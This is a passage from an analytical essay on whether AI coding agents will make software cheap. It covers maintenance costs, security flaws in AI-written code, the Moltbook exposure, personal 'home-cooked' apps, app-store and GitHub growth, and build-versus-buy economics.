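Take the $2 million product from the earlier example, which needed 40,000 users at $50 each. If coding is 30 percent of the cost and becomes 20 times cheaper, the part in brackets is 0.70 + 0.015, or 0.715. The total falls by 28.5 percent, to $1.43 million, and the product still needs 28,600 users. The share of 30 percent is an assumption, so it is worth seeing what happens when it changes:

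| What becomes cheaper | Cost of the first copy | Users needed at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Coding (30% of cost), 20 times | $1,430,000 | 28,600 |
| Coding (30%), completely free | $1,400,000 | 28,000 |
| Coding (60%), 20 times | $860,000 | 17,200 |
| Coding (30%), 20 times, and the rest, 5 times | $310,000 | 6,200 |
| Everything, 20 times | $100,000 | 2,000 |

After the first twentyfold cut, coding accounts for $30,000 of the $1.43 million, so making it free would save only that much. Even if coding cost nothing, the other work would have to become at least 70 times cheaper for F to fall to $20,000.

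The law allows much larger savings on small programs. People who make an app for themselves already know what they want, and they can test it by using it. If writing the code was 95 percent of the cost and becomes 20 times cheaper, the total cost falls by about 90 percent. Amodei's claim is therefore most plausible for programs like his meeting app.

The other 70 percent may not stay the same, because there is fairly good evidence that agents are taking over that work too. Carlini had one agent criticize the compiler's design, another work on the documentation and another remove duplicate code. At OpenAI, between August and October, agents succeeded in 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analysis tasks, compared with 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. AI's abilities therefore don't divide neatly between coding and other work, and some of the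 hardest tasks to automate are coding tasks.

Cheap code can also shorten the time it takes to decide what to build. A team that once spent a month arguing over a specification can now make three rough versions and let customers choose. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can now try out an experimental tool in one day, down from several.

Choosing the direction has changed less. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August, and that tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of people's time. Amdahl's law describes this kind of limit. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex,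 and one said his idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained that the agents lacked taste and produced "AI slop".

Waiting also adds to the remaining cost. A careful company won't trust a payroll program until it has handled real employees through a few month ends, and preferably the end of a tax year. An agent can simulate a thousand month ends in an afternoon, but someone has to know which unusual cases to include, such as an employee who changes her name, moves abroad and takes unpaid leave in the same week. For a large new product, a total between the table's figures of $310,000 and $1.43 million seems more likely at present than one close to zero. Even at the lower figure, the maker would need to find 6,200 customers.

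## What it costs to keep a program working

A program costs money for as long as someone relies on it. Its cost of ownership is what hosting, repair, security, compliance and support cost after it first works. The main objection to Amodei's prediction is that cheap code doesn't make software cheap, because AI has mostly cut the cost of the first working copy and ownership often costs more than that.

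The objection that programs still need upkeep is most serious for those with few users. A security fix takes the same work whether ten people use the program or ten thousand, so upkeep, like writing the program, is largely a fixed cost. A SaaS company spreads that cost over its customers, but people who make their own programs pay for all of it themselves. If upkeep stays expensive, a program may need many users to justify the expense, even when writing it costs nothing.

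### The parts of ownership

Hosting is usually the cheapest part. A small server at $10 a month still comes to $600 over five years, which may be more than the app cost to make.

A program needs repair even if nobody changes it, because it depends on other companies' services. A salon's booking page might take payments through one company and send reminders through another, and either company can change how its service works. In TechRadar's *Why cheaper code does not necessarily mean cheaper software*, a co-founder of Bluedot, which sells a meeting notetaker, gives the example of a calendar connection that stops working after such a change without anyone noticing for two weeks.

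A program can also need a security fix without having changed, because someone discovers a flaw in a component it has always used. Jan Čurn, who runs the AI marketplace Apify, expects such fixes to become more pressing as AI finds flaws that nobody knew about, according to IT Brew's *Return of the SaaSpocalypse* (2026).

Data protection matters once a program holds other people's information. Bluedot's co-founder observes that buyers ask vendors where they store recordings and whether they train AI on them, but almost nobody asks their own engineers the same questions. Large companies also audit software before they use it. In Entrepreneur's *Vibe Coding Has Everyone Predicting the End of SaaS*, the founder of Jitbit, a software vendor, describes a three-month security review that ended with the customer's testers attacking his product before the customer had paid for a single user. Buying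 software therefore doesn't avoid these reviews, but a vendor can reuse many of its answers for the next customer.

Someone also has to help users and take responsibility for failures. If payroll stops on a Friday evening, a vendor may be required by contract to respond within an hour, and the customer may be able to sue it. A company that made its own payroll program has to find the employee who made it, and that employee may have left.

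Both of these writers sell software, so they have a reason to make ownership sound expensive. Bluedot's co-founder concedes that building a tool is often better than buying one when the tool is narrow, has one owner and handles no sensitive data.

### Maintenance as a share of lifetime cost

Programmers have long believed that maintenance costs more than development. For *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (1978), Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins surveyed 120 organizations, and 69 replied. Maintenance and enhancement took up much of these organizations' programming resources, and rough estimates at the time put the share as high as 75 to 80 percent. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Software evolution is costly*, puts maintenance at about 60 percent of lifetime cost and adds that software would be costly to maintain even if development were free.

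These percentages are uncertain. A table from the University of Cantabria lists figures published between 1979 and 2000 that range from over 50 to over 90 percent, but some measure staff time, while others measure annual budgets or total cost. In *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, Minkiewicz says maintenance is generally believed to make up 65 to 85 percent of the cost of ownership, and notes that there are few studies.

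Maintenance takes up most of developers' time, according to Shape of Code's *Coding agents as developer tool or tool front end?* (2026). Yet according to a 2017 calculation on the same blog, based on IBM data, maintaining an average application costs only 0.81 times as much as developing it. Both can be true. Suppose a company builds ten programs for $100,000 each. It spends $20,000 maintaining each of nine before abandoning them, and $600,000 maintaining the tenth over many years. Maintenance costs $780,000 in total, less than the $1 million spent on development. But anyone who looks only at the program still in use will find that it cost six times as much to maintain as to build.

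Much of what companies call maintenance is also optional. In the 1978 survey, 17.4 percent of the effort went into correcting faults, 18.2 percent into adapting programs to changes around them, and 60.3 percent into improving them. These figures are survey answers, and *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* contrasts them with measurements from three products, including the Linux kernel. If the survey figures are even roughly right, someone happy with a homemade tool could skip more than half of the usual maintenance.

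Cheap code also raises maintenance's share of a program's total cost without making maintenance more expensive. If a program costs $100,000 to build and $100,000 to maintain, and the cost of building it falls to $5,000, maintenance rises from 50 to 95 percent of the total. The owner's total cost falls by almost half, from $200,000 to $105,000.

### Five years with a $500 tool

Suppose a tool costs $500 to build and needs two hours of a person's work each month, at $80 an hour. Upkeep comes to $160 a month, or $9,600 over five years, about 19 times the cost of building the tool. If AI made building it free, the owner would save only about 5 percent of the five-year total.

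The result depends almost entirely on the two hours, which are an assumption:

| Attention per month | Upkeep over five years | Total, including $500 to build |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $9,600 | $10,100 |
| 30 minutes | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| 10 minutes | $800 | $1,300 |
| None | $0 | $500 |

On the same figures, a maker who rents the tool out and earns $50 per user per year above marginal cost needs 41 users to break even. That covers $1,920 of upkeep each year and a fifth of the building cost, or $2,020 in total. If the code were free, the maker would still need 39 users, but if upkeep fell to ten minutes a month, six would be enough. For a small tool like this one, Amodei's point about amortization therefore depends more on cheap upkeep than on cheap code.

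### Deciding what the program must do

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which lie in deciding exactly what the program must do, and accidental ones, which lie in expressing it in code. For example, a salon's booking rule is easy to code once the owner has decided whether a customer can book a two-hour treatment with a stylist who leaves in ninety minutes.

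Brooks argued that better tools remove only accidental difficulty. They could make programmers ten times as productive only if accidental difficulty took up nine-tenths of the work, and he doubted that it did. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. He expected no single invention, including AI, to bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, because the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

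Upkeep never ends while a program is in use. Brooks wrote that all successful software gets changed, because users think of new uses for it and because laws, machines and other programs change around it. When a tax rule changes halfway through the year, someone has to decide how the payroll program should treat an employee who started in January. AI can code the new rule in seconds, but only after someone has made that decision.

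Brooks was writing about the AI of the 1980s, such as expert systems, which followed rules collected from human specialists. Today's coding agents also do some of the design work. They make it easier to follow his advice to build quick prototypes, which he gave because he thought clients couldn't say precisely what they wanted until they had tried some versions. But he noted that prototypes typically do the main task and ignore invalid input and unusual cases. Someone who vibe codes a prototype and then relies on it will have to deal with those cases later, as upkeep.

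### Flaws in AI-written code

Upkeep will cost more if AI writes code with more faults. Veracode, which sells security tools, gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 language models, and the code had security flaws in 45 percent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the figure at 44 percent in the latest round of tests. Code from the best model, GPT-5.5, had security flaws 32 percent of the time.

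The average combines very different results for different types of flaw. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 83 percent of the tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form. They passed only 15 percent of the tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run harmful code in other visitors' browsers. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing more about how data moves through the program.

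These figures don't mean that 44 percent of AI-written programs are unsafe, because Veracode chose tasks in which security mattered, gave no instructions about security, and tested bare models rather than agents that can check their own work. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on code from 6,299 real public projects, before and after 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) made by AI assistants. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem of any kind, and 1.7 percent introduced a security problem.

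Nearly nine in ten of the problems were untidy code, such as unused variables, and the assistants removed slightly more of these than they added. But they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Almost 23 percent of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were still in the latest version. The study has no comparable figures for commits written by people, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

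GitClear and GitKraken's analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 suggests that companies are creating more maintenance work for later. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplicated code rose by 81 percent, which makes repairs harder because a programmer who fixes a fault in one copy has to find the others. Code that hides errors without dealing with their causes rose by 47 percent, and updating of code more than a year old fell by 74 percent.

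Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses records from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, completed tasks per developer rose by 34 percent and bugs per developer by 54 percent, which implies about 15 percent more bugs per task. Bugs per coding task may have fallen, because the number of coding tasks per team tripled. But failures in live systems per code change also more than tripled, which is harder to attribute to the larger volume of work. Teams also deleted far more code relative to what they added. Faros says this could mean that they were redoing bad AI code, replacing old systems, or improving code they had never liked. Faros sells tools for measuring software development, and its figures are correlations.

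### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how a vibe-coded program can work well and still be unsafe. Its founder said he hadn't written any of the code. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site and within minutes found a key to its database in the code that every visitor's browser downloads.

Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may read and change each record. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that those rules were missing, so anyone with the key could read and change almost everything. The database exposed 1.5 million tokens that controlled agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some containing keys to users' OpenAI accounts. The researchers proved they could change data by editing a live post.

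Moltbook's team closed the holes in a little over three hours, with Wiz's help. It took four rounds of fixes because the researchers kept finding more exposures. The repair was quick, but someone had to know that the rules should exist. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

### Agents as maintainers

Agents could also do the upkeep. If an agent handled each month's repairs for $10 and a person spent 15 minutes checking them, maintaining the $500 tool for five years would cost $1,800 instead of $9,600.

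*Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair on Linux drivers, the programs that let the operating system control devices. Drivers rely on shared parts of Linux that change often, and a change to the most widely used part can affect about 5,300 driver files. The researchers gave AI models old drivers to update and compared the results with Linux developers' own updates.

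In 134 cases the old driver no longer compiled. A DeepSeek model produced a version that compiled in 79 percent of these cases, and 41 percent strictly matched the developers' fix. Requiring a strict match is too harsh, because there can be several good ways to fix a driver. The researchers also read the versions that differed and accepted some of them, which raises the model's success rate to about 69 percent.

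In another 182 cases the old driver still compiled, but developers had moved to a newer method. The model succeeded in only about 9 percent of these, even counting fixes that differed from the developers' but that the researchers accepted. In 109 cases it changed nothing. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also strictly matched the developers' fix in only about 3 percent of these cases, though stronger models might do better. Many security problems are like this, because an unsafe program usually runs well, as Moltbook did.

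People also make mistakes when they maintain software. Yang and colleagues describe a programmer who used an automatic rule to convert seven Linux drivers for LED lights. The change introduced a memory fault into four of them, where it remained for more than four years.

Maintaining a program also takes many successive changes, and mistakes can accumulate. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents make three successive changes to real Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent worked once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When everything from the earlier tasks also had to keep working, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent.

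The cause was mostly faults left over from earlier changes. When an agent's own code passed all the earlier tests, the agent did about as well building on it as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues hid those tests from the agents, whereas a software company can run its tests after every change and have the agent fix whatever fails. A shopkeeper who vibe codes a stock list probably has no tests, and may not discover for months that a change broke the reordering.

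*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to rely on tests. The agents' initial code had to pass the existing tests, but agents that then built on it usually did worse than agents that built on people's code, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest warning sign was small differences in how the code handled errors and invalid input. The study used older models, including GPT-5, which may explain some of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that code became needlessly long about seven times as fast when agents worked on it as it did in 473 real projects.

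### Rewriting instead of maintaining

If code is cheap enough, an owner can have an agent write a new program when the old one becomes hard to maintain. Building a new $500 tool every year would cost $2,500 over five years. If this made other upkeep unnecessary, the owner would save about three-quarters of the original $10,100. A program that someone uses only once needs no upkeep or replacement.

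Ford gives two examples of large rewrites. The maintainer of chardet, a library that works out how a text file encodes its characters, rebuilt it from scratch with Claude. The team behind Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, used agents to translate about 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. Both new versions worked, although chardet's original author disputed whether the rewrite was legitimate. Bun's code doubled in length, and Ford doesn't know whether that reflects lower quality or the new language's extra checks.

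Ford also describes a more ambitious plan, which some platforms already follow in part. The owner keeps a detailed description of what the program must do, along with tests that it does so, and agents regenerate the code whenever the description changes. This would get rid of duplicated and badly organized code, which is accidental difficulty in Brooks's sense. But someone would still have to maintain the description. If a salon's program has been extended over three years to handle gift vouchers, late cancellations and a stylist who works alternate Saturdays, the description has to include all of them or the next version will lose them. The chardet and Bun teams each had a working program to compare the new one with.

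Rewriting makes the most sense for small programs that store little data, because the owner can check them quickly and has few records to move. It makes less sense for a payroll system, where a mistake in the new version could underpay 500 people.

### Responsibility

Agents can already take over some of the support. Bluedot's co-founder notes that HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, charges $0.50 for each customer conversation its agent resolves and nothing for those the agent hands to a person. An agent could also draft answers to a security questionnaire or collect the records an auditor asks for.

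Jitbit's founder points out that an agent can't sign a contract with a liability clause, be sued or appear before a regulator. A company has to make a person responsible for the program or pay a vendor to take on that responsibility. The cost depends on how much harm a failure could do, so a program that holds medical records needs someone accountable even if its code cost five cents.

Agents may make a company less dependent on the employee who built a tool, since a successor can ask an agent to explain the code. But the agent may not be able to explain why the program pays one supplier two days early if that was agreed in a phone call and never written down.

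Some of these costs could rise as code gets cheaper. Ford says security and operations staff already see new applications appearing everywhere, built by everyone. A company that replaces one rented program with twenty homemade ones has to review all twenty and know who is responsible for each.

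## Programs made for one person or one occasion

The app in Amodei's example would need little work besides writing the code, and no upkeep after the meeting. Software like this should therefore be the most likely to become nearly free if code becomes cheap.

### From spreadsheets to throwaway code

People made programs for themselves and their friends long before AI could write them. End-user programming is programming by people who want a result for their own use and don't write software for a living, and the spreadsheet has been its most successful tool. A shopkeeper's formula that adds up the week's sales and subtracts the rent is a small program, and the shopkeeper can change it without asking anyone. The blog post *Situated Software* (2004) describes the spreadsheet as one of the earliest forms of situated software, a term that Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, had recently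 coined.

Shirky's essay *Situated Software* (2004) defined situated software as software designed for a particular group in a particular situation. His students had already been making it. In November 2002, two of them launched Teachers on the Run, a site where students in their department could comment anonymously on professors and vote on one another's comments. The department's students, about 200 in all, cast over a thousand votes in 24 hours. RateMyProfessors.com had offered many more features for years, but nobody in the department had used it.

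Other students wrote a program that let people pool their orders for parts such as chips and motors to get a discount. A public site would have needed advance payment or a rating system to deal with people who didn't pay. The students only made it easy to see who hadn't paid, because everyone knew each other and nobody wanted the embarrassment. Mercata and MobShop, two public group-buying sites, needed crowds of buyers to produce savings and failed because they never attracted enough people.

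Shirky pointed out that a program is expensive partly because its maker has to attract enough users to pay for it. This complicates the break-even formula, which treats the fixed cost, F, as independent of the number of users. A program for a dozen colleagues may not need any of the accounts, password resets, payments and protection against abuse that a program for 40,000 strangers needs. F was therefore already much lower for small groups when people wrote every line by hand.

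Shirky made a similar argument about time. He called the expectation that software should last "the temporal version of scale", because people want a program to last for years partly to justify what it cost. He observed that businesses already have well-paid teams spend hundreds of hours on slides for a single meeting, so a program for a single meeting need not be absurd. Amodei gave a very similar example 22 years later. But Shirky expected situated software to serve groups who had never been able to get a program for a handful of people to use for a few months, and mostly not to replace other kinds of software.

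The writer Robin Sloan made an app for four people, all in his family. They had kept in touch through Tapstack, a simple app for sending photos and videos, until it closed in 2019. *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (Sloan, 2020) describes how he replaced it with BoopSnoop, which only his family can use. It has no login or contact list because its users are always the same four people. He built it in about a week, but he spent roughly half of that time on Apple's procedures for signing and installing apps, so free code would have saved him half a week at most.

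BoopSnoop has needed very little upkeep. In the first two years Sloan added one feature, at his mother's request. In February 2025 his family was still using the app, and he reported that he had changed "literally nothing". Its build number had gone up by four in a year, probably because Apple's test versions expire after 90 days and he had to upload the app again each time. This upkeep takes far less than two hours a month. The app does one thing and deletes messages once someone has seen them, so little can go wrong.

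In *Five years of home-cooked apps* (2025), Sloan compares Claude and similar models to food processors for people who program the way others cook at home. But he has come to value control most. Companies kept redesigning the commercial apps he used and filling them with AI features, while his own apps stayed as they were. That is a reason to make a program even if a better one is free. In *Welcome to puzzlespace* (2025), he also mentions small programs he has for his businesses, one that prints shipping labels and another that manages an olive oil company's annual subscriptions. All of these programs are personal, but he uses them repeatedly.

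Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who coined the term "vibe coding", wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that code was "suddenly free, ephemeral, malleable, discardable after single use", and that he had made entire apps just to find one bug. Willison records that two months earlier Karpathy had called coding agents "net unhelpful" for nanochat, a project of about 8,000 lines that he wanted other people to read and modify. Karpathy thought the agents improved sharply in December, but the standard was also different, because an app made to find a bug has done its job once he finds the bug, even if the code is badly written.

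In June 2026, commenting on Claude Fable 5, Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his own demand for it was growing substantially. He attributed this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. One of his examples was a single-use app for tracking the experiments in one project, instead of a general product. However, he is an expert programmer, and most of his examples, such as larger test suites and faster code, are things programmers want. Demand for software from people in other jobs, such as hairdressers, may not grow in the same way.

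### Four programs

Whether a throwaway program will do depends on what its users need to share and keep. Four cases show how much this varies:

| | Other people on the same program | Lasting data | Shared standards | Legal correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App for one meeting | Yes, but only those present | Perhaps some notes | No | Rarely |
| Wedding seating plan | No | Until the wedding | No | No |
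| Messaging service | Yes, everyone the user wants to reach | Usually | Yes, if people use different programs | Some, mainly on privacy |
| Payroll system | No, only a few staff | For years | Yes, with banks and tax offices | Yes |

The people at a meeting can all open the same link, but if 50 people take a minute each to do so, and their time is worth $50 an hour, joining costs about $40, many times more than the tokens. They may also be able to use the group chat on their phones for free. A new app is worth the trouble only if it does something the chat can't, such as ranking the audience's questions by votes and hiding the ones the speaker has answered.

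A wedding seating plan is a good use for a program made for one occasion. Suppose a couple has 120 guests and 12 tables of ten, and wants to seat certain friends together and keep apart two uncles who don't speak to each other. The number of possible arrangements has more than 100 digits, which is too many to try. A short program can start with any arrangement, count a penalty for each broken wish, swap guests at random and keep the swaps that reduce the total penalty. The couple can check the result by reading 12 lists of names, so they don't need to understand the code. If two guests cancel shortly before the wedding, they can run the program again.

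A messaging service is different because its value depends on who else uses it. BoopSnoop works well for four people, but Sloan's mother can't use it to write to her dentist. If every group made its own app, a person might need one for the family, another for the football team and several more for work. Email avoids this because different email programs follow the same standards, so someone could vibe code a personal one and still reach everyone. But email works this way only because so many people adopted those standards, and an agent that writes code for a few cents can't get people to agree on a standard.

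A payroll system needs few users in any one company, so the network effect hardly matters, but employers have to follow the same laws. If a tax rule changes and 10,000 employers each spend two hours checking that their own program handles it correctly, at $80 an hour, they spend $1.6 million in total. A single supplier could spend 200 hours on the same rule for $16,000. That difference would remain even if the code were free. The payroll program also has to keep records for years and produce files that banks and tax offices accept. Mistakes are harder to notice in a payslip, which can look right and be wrong, than in the seating plan, where the couple would soon notice the two uncles at the same table.

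Single-use software therefore suits the meeting and the wedding, but it suits the other two cases badly, for reasons that have little to do with the cost of code. But a program made for one occasion can end up in regular use. If a wedding planner likes the seating program and starts using it for every client, it will soon hold hundreds of people's names, diets and family quarrels. Willison warned in 2025 that people often face pressure to put a prototype into real use if it is good enough.

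### Programs made and programs used

People are making far more programs. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell to a low of about 420,000 in 2022, rose to about 600,000 in 2025, and reached about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier (The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026). At that pace, the year's total would pass the record of 890,000, which developers set in 2016 without AI.

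Use has barely changed. Downloads rose by 3 percent in 2025 and by 2 percent in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. The 2026 increase was roughly 350 million downloads. If the 280,000 or so additional apps got all of these, they averaged about 1,200 each. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* cautions that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from what it collects. Errors in that extrapolation could easily account for a 2 percent rise, but are unlikely to account for a doubling.

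Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent seven weeks building a news reader with the help of AI. About 1,300 people downloaded it and he made about $500, or about $70 per week of work. His second app, which turns photos into digital stamps, took about a week and earned about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads. Both apps are tiny by the standards of commercial software.

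App stores are also the wrong place to look for the kind of software Amodei describes. Apple reviews 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours, which can be too long for an app made for a single meeting. BoopSnoop has never been in the store either. Most of the new apps were made for strangers, so their weak downloads are evidence of how hard it is to find customers, but little evidence of whether people find their own programs useful. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run the App Store, did describe vibe-coded apps as "stuff that somebody might use once", but he didn't say how many there were.

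GitHub, where programmers keep and share code, hosts more of the software that never reaches an app store. Developers created over 121 million repositories, or project folders, there in 2025, almost a fifth of all those on the site, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Activity rose much faster in 2026. Developers and their agents made 1.4 billion commits, or saved changes, in April and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026).

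A fivefold rise in commits doesn't mean five times as many programs, because an agent can save its work dozens of times while it builds one. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), new repositories with instructions for agents had on average eight times as many commits as those without. The number of repositories that each developer worked on rose by only 10 percent in a year, but new repositories accounted for about 55 percent of all commits since June. The number of public projects has also grown quickly outside the software industry. In GitHub's sample, construction had 17 or 18 times as many as in 2022.

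The best evidence about people who can't program comes from Lovable, a Swedish company whose users describe a website or app and get a working one. Its users start about a million projects a week, according to CzechCrunch's *Kódovat s nimi může každý*. Business Standard's *Lovable's $13.3 billion valuation puts AI coding's SaaS challenge in focus* (2026) reports that they had made over 60 million projects by August 2026, and that the finished sites and apps received over 900 million visits a month.

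That averages 15 visits per project per month. A maker who opened the app every other day could account for all of them. Visits are probably spread very unevenly across projects. If one project in a hundred got 90 percent of the visits, each of those would get about 1,350 a month and each of the rest between one and two. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reports that 80 percent of the company's builders are non-technical, but also that eight in ten plan to make money from what they build. Most of them will therefore need customers, because they hope to open what Sloan would call a restaurant.

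None of these figures gives the share of programs that people use more than briefly. Even if somebody measured it, the number would be hard to interpret, because a count of visits doesn't show whether people stopped using a program because it had done its job or because it had failed. A couple might open a seating program on three evenings and then have no more need for it, while a shop owner might abandon a stock list after three evenings because it didn't work for the shop.

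### Bread machines and hidden programs

In *The bread paradox* (2026), Westenberg expects people to go on paying for software, however cheap it becomes to make their own, because making something takes mental effort that people forget about. Her example is her bread machine, which cost about $100. It kneads and bakes at the press of a button, and a bag of flour costing two or three dollars makes about ten loaves. But she has used it perhaps twice in three years and buys a sliced loaf every week, because baking means remembering the yeast and cleaning the machine afterwards.

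The time involved supports her argument. She says a homemade loaf saves about three dollars. If filling and cleaning the machine takes 15 minutes, baking saves $12 an hour, and many people would rather have the 15 minutes. Describing an app, trying it and explaining what is wrong with it also takes effort, so someone with a tolerable booking system may never start.

Bread is a favorable example for Westenberg's argument, though, because most people want much the same loaf and can buy it at any grocery store, whereas no store sells a seating plan for a particular couple's guests. Sloan's comparison with home cooking leads to a different conclusion, since many people cook dinner even though restaurants exist, because they enjoy cooking or want the meal made a certain way. A loaf also lasts only a few days, while BoopSnoop took one week of work and has lasted for years. Westenberg's argument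 is strongest for programs where a standard product suits nearly everyone and making your own requires ongoing work.

People can also get custom software without deciding to make any. A couple can give an AI assistant their wedding guest list and ask who should sit where. The assistant may write a program, run it, and return 12 lists of names, and the couple may never know the program existed. In *On the various "Year In Review 2025" blogs* (2026), chrisrng suggests treating code this way, as something to produce when needed that doesn't have to become a system someone maintains. Karpathy expects AI models to answer more often with images, slides and web apps, because people dislike reading long text. A person who asks about a mortgage might then get a working calculator instead of three paragraphs.

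If people choose whatever is most convenient, they may choose this kind of software, because asking for a seating plan is easier than choosing a wedding app, creating an account and learning the menus. In Westenberg's terms, the customer is still buying bread, but the bakery now makes each loaf to order. The couple pay an AI company for the result, so they are hardly making their own software as Sloan does, and they don't get the control he values. These programs would also be missing from every count of apps and repositories.

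Nolan, in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026), mentions people who had never written a line of code using Claude Code to book theater tickets and file taxes. Both tasks still depend on rules or systems that many people share. A tax return has to follow current law, and a user who never sees the program would have trouble noticing a mistake in it. An agent can write any code to book a theater seat, but it has to reserve the seat in the theater's own system, or the theater could sell the same seat to someone else.

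## Whether companies will build instead of buy

Most software that businesses pay for is more like the theater's booking system than the seating plan, because many people rely on the same records for years. Cheap code could still lead a company to write such a program itself. Economists call this choice "make or buy" and were studying it before software was sold.

### Coase and Williamson

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people instead of buying each piece of work on the market because using a market has costs beyond the price. A buyer has to find suppliers, negotiate a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. Economists now call these transaction costs. Organizing work inside a company is costly too, because managers have to direct it, and they do so less well as the company takes on more. Coase concluded that a company keeps taking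 on tasks until organizing one more would cost as much as buying it.

By this reasoning, a company should build a program if:

cost of writing and maintaining it + cost of organizing the work < price + cost of contracting

Suppose a program for travel expenses costs $30,000 a year to rent, and that choosing the vendor, reviewing its security and negotiating renewals take another $10,000 of staff time. Writing and maintaining one by hand would cost $120,000 a year, and managing that work would cost $15,000. The company rents, because $40,000 is less than $135,000. If coding agents cut the $120,000 to $20,000, building costs $35,000 and is slightly cheaper. A payroll program might cost the same to rent but $45,000 a year to manage in-house, because it needs lawyers and auditors. The company should keep renting that program even if the code is free.

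Coase thought the telephone would tend to make companies larger because it made distant work cheaper to organize. But he noted that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, so their effect on company size depends on which cost falls further. Coding agents affect both costs. An agent that can write an expenses program can also compare ten vendors' contracts and move the company's records from one vendor to another.

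Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea from the 1970s onwards, explained why some contracts are riskier than others. He emphasized asset specificity, which means that an investment is worth much less outside one relationship. A company choosing an expenses program may have ten vendors competing for its business. Once it has spent a year training staff and connecting the program to its accounts, it depends on the vendor it chose, which can raise the price at renewal. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" and thought it was an important reason for companies to do work themselves.

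Cheap AI therefore makes building cheaper, but if it also makes leaving a vendor cheaper, buying becomes less risky and companies have less reason to build. It can also lower prices for customers that never build anything. In the expenses example, because the company could write its own program, the vendor might cut its price from $30,000 to just under $25,000 to keep the customer. The company would then save about $5,000 a year without building anything.

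### Two surveys

The larger of two recent surveys comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations in May and June. Among respondents whose organizations use AI regularly, 32 percent said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents.

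This figure doesn't measure how much spending moved. A company that turned down a $50 add-on counts the same as one that turned down a $5 million accounting system. If every organization rented 100 programs and 32 percent of organizations each turned down one more, the avoided purchases would equal about 0.3 percent of all the programs rented. The figure also doesn't show whether these organizations built what they hadn't bought. And turning down a new product is easier than canceling one that staff already use, so a vendor could keep all its customers even if a third of companies answered yes.

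Only about two in ten respondents said their organizations were using coding agents at scale, so some organizations must have decided against buying software while still trying the agents out. They may have based that decision on a prototype.

The answers varied by industry, from 41 percent in technology to 19 percent in insurance and 17 percent in the public sector. Technology companies already employ programmers and people who know how to manage them, so Coase's cost of organizing the work is lower there. Healthcare came second at 39 percent, which is surprising for an industry with so much sensitive data. But only 47 people from healthcare answered the question, so that figure could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

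Tinkoff and colleagues also identified 92 "high performers", people who credited AI with at least 5 percent of their organization's operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly half of them reported turning down a purchase, compared with 31 percent of the others. This doesn't show that building software raised profits. A company with good engineers might both build more and profit more from AI, and enthusiasts may overestimate AI's contribution. High performers were also about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, so token costs matter even to companies that say AI is profitable for them.

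Retool (2026) is more directly relevant to Amodei's argument. In late 2025 the company, which sells a platform for building internal business software, surveyed 817 of its customers and other builders. It found that 35 percent of teams had replaced at least one SaaS tool with one they built, and 78 percent expected to build more in 2026. The sample is badly skewed toward people who already build software, most of whom pay Retool to help them do it. Even in this group, nearly two-thirds of teams hadn't replaced a single tool. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the share of teams that have replaced one may have risen.

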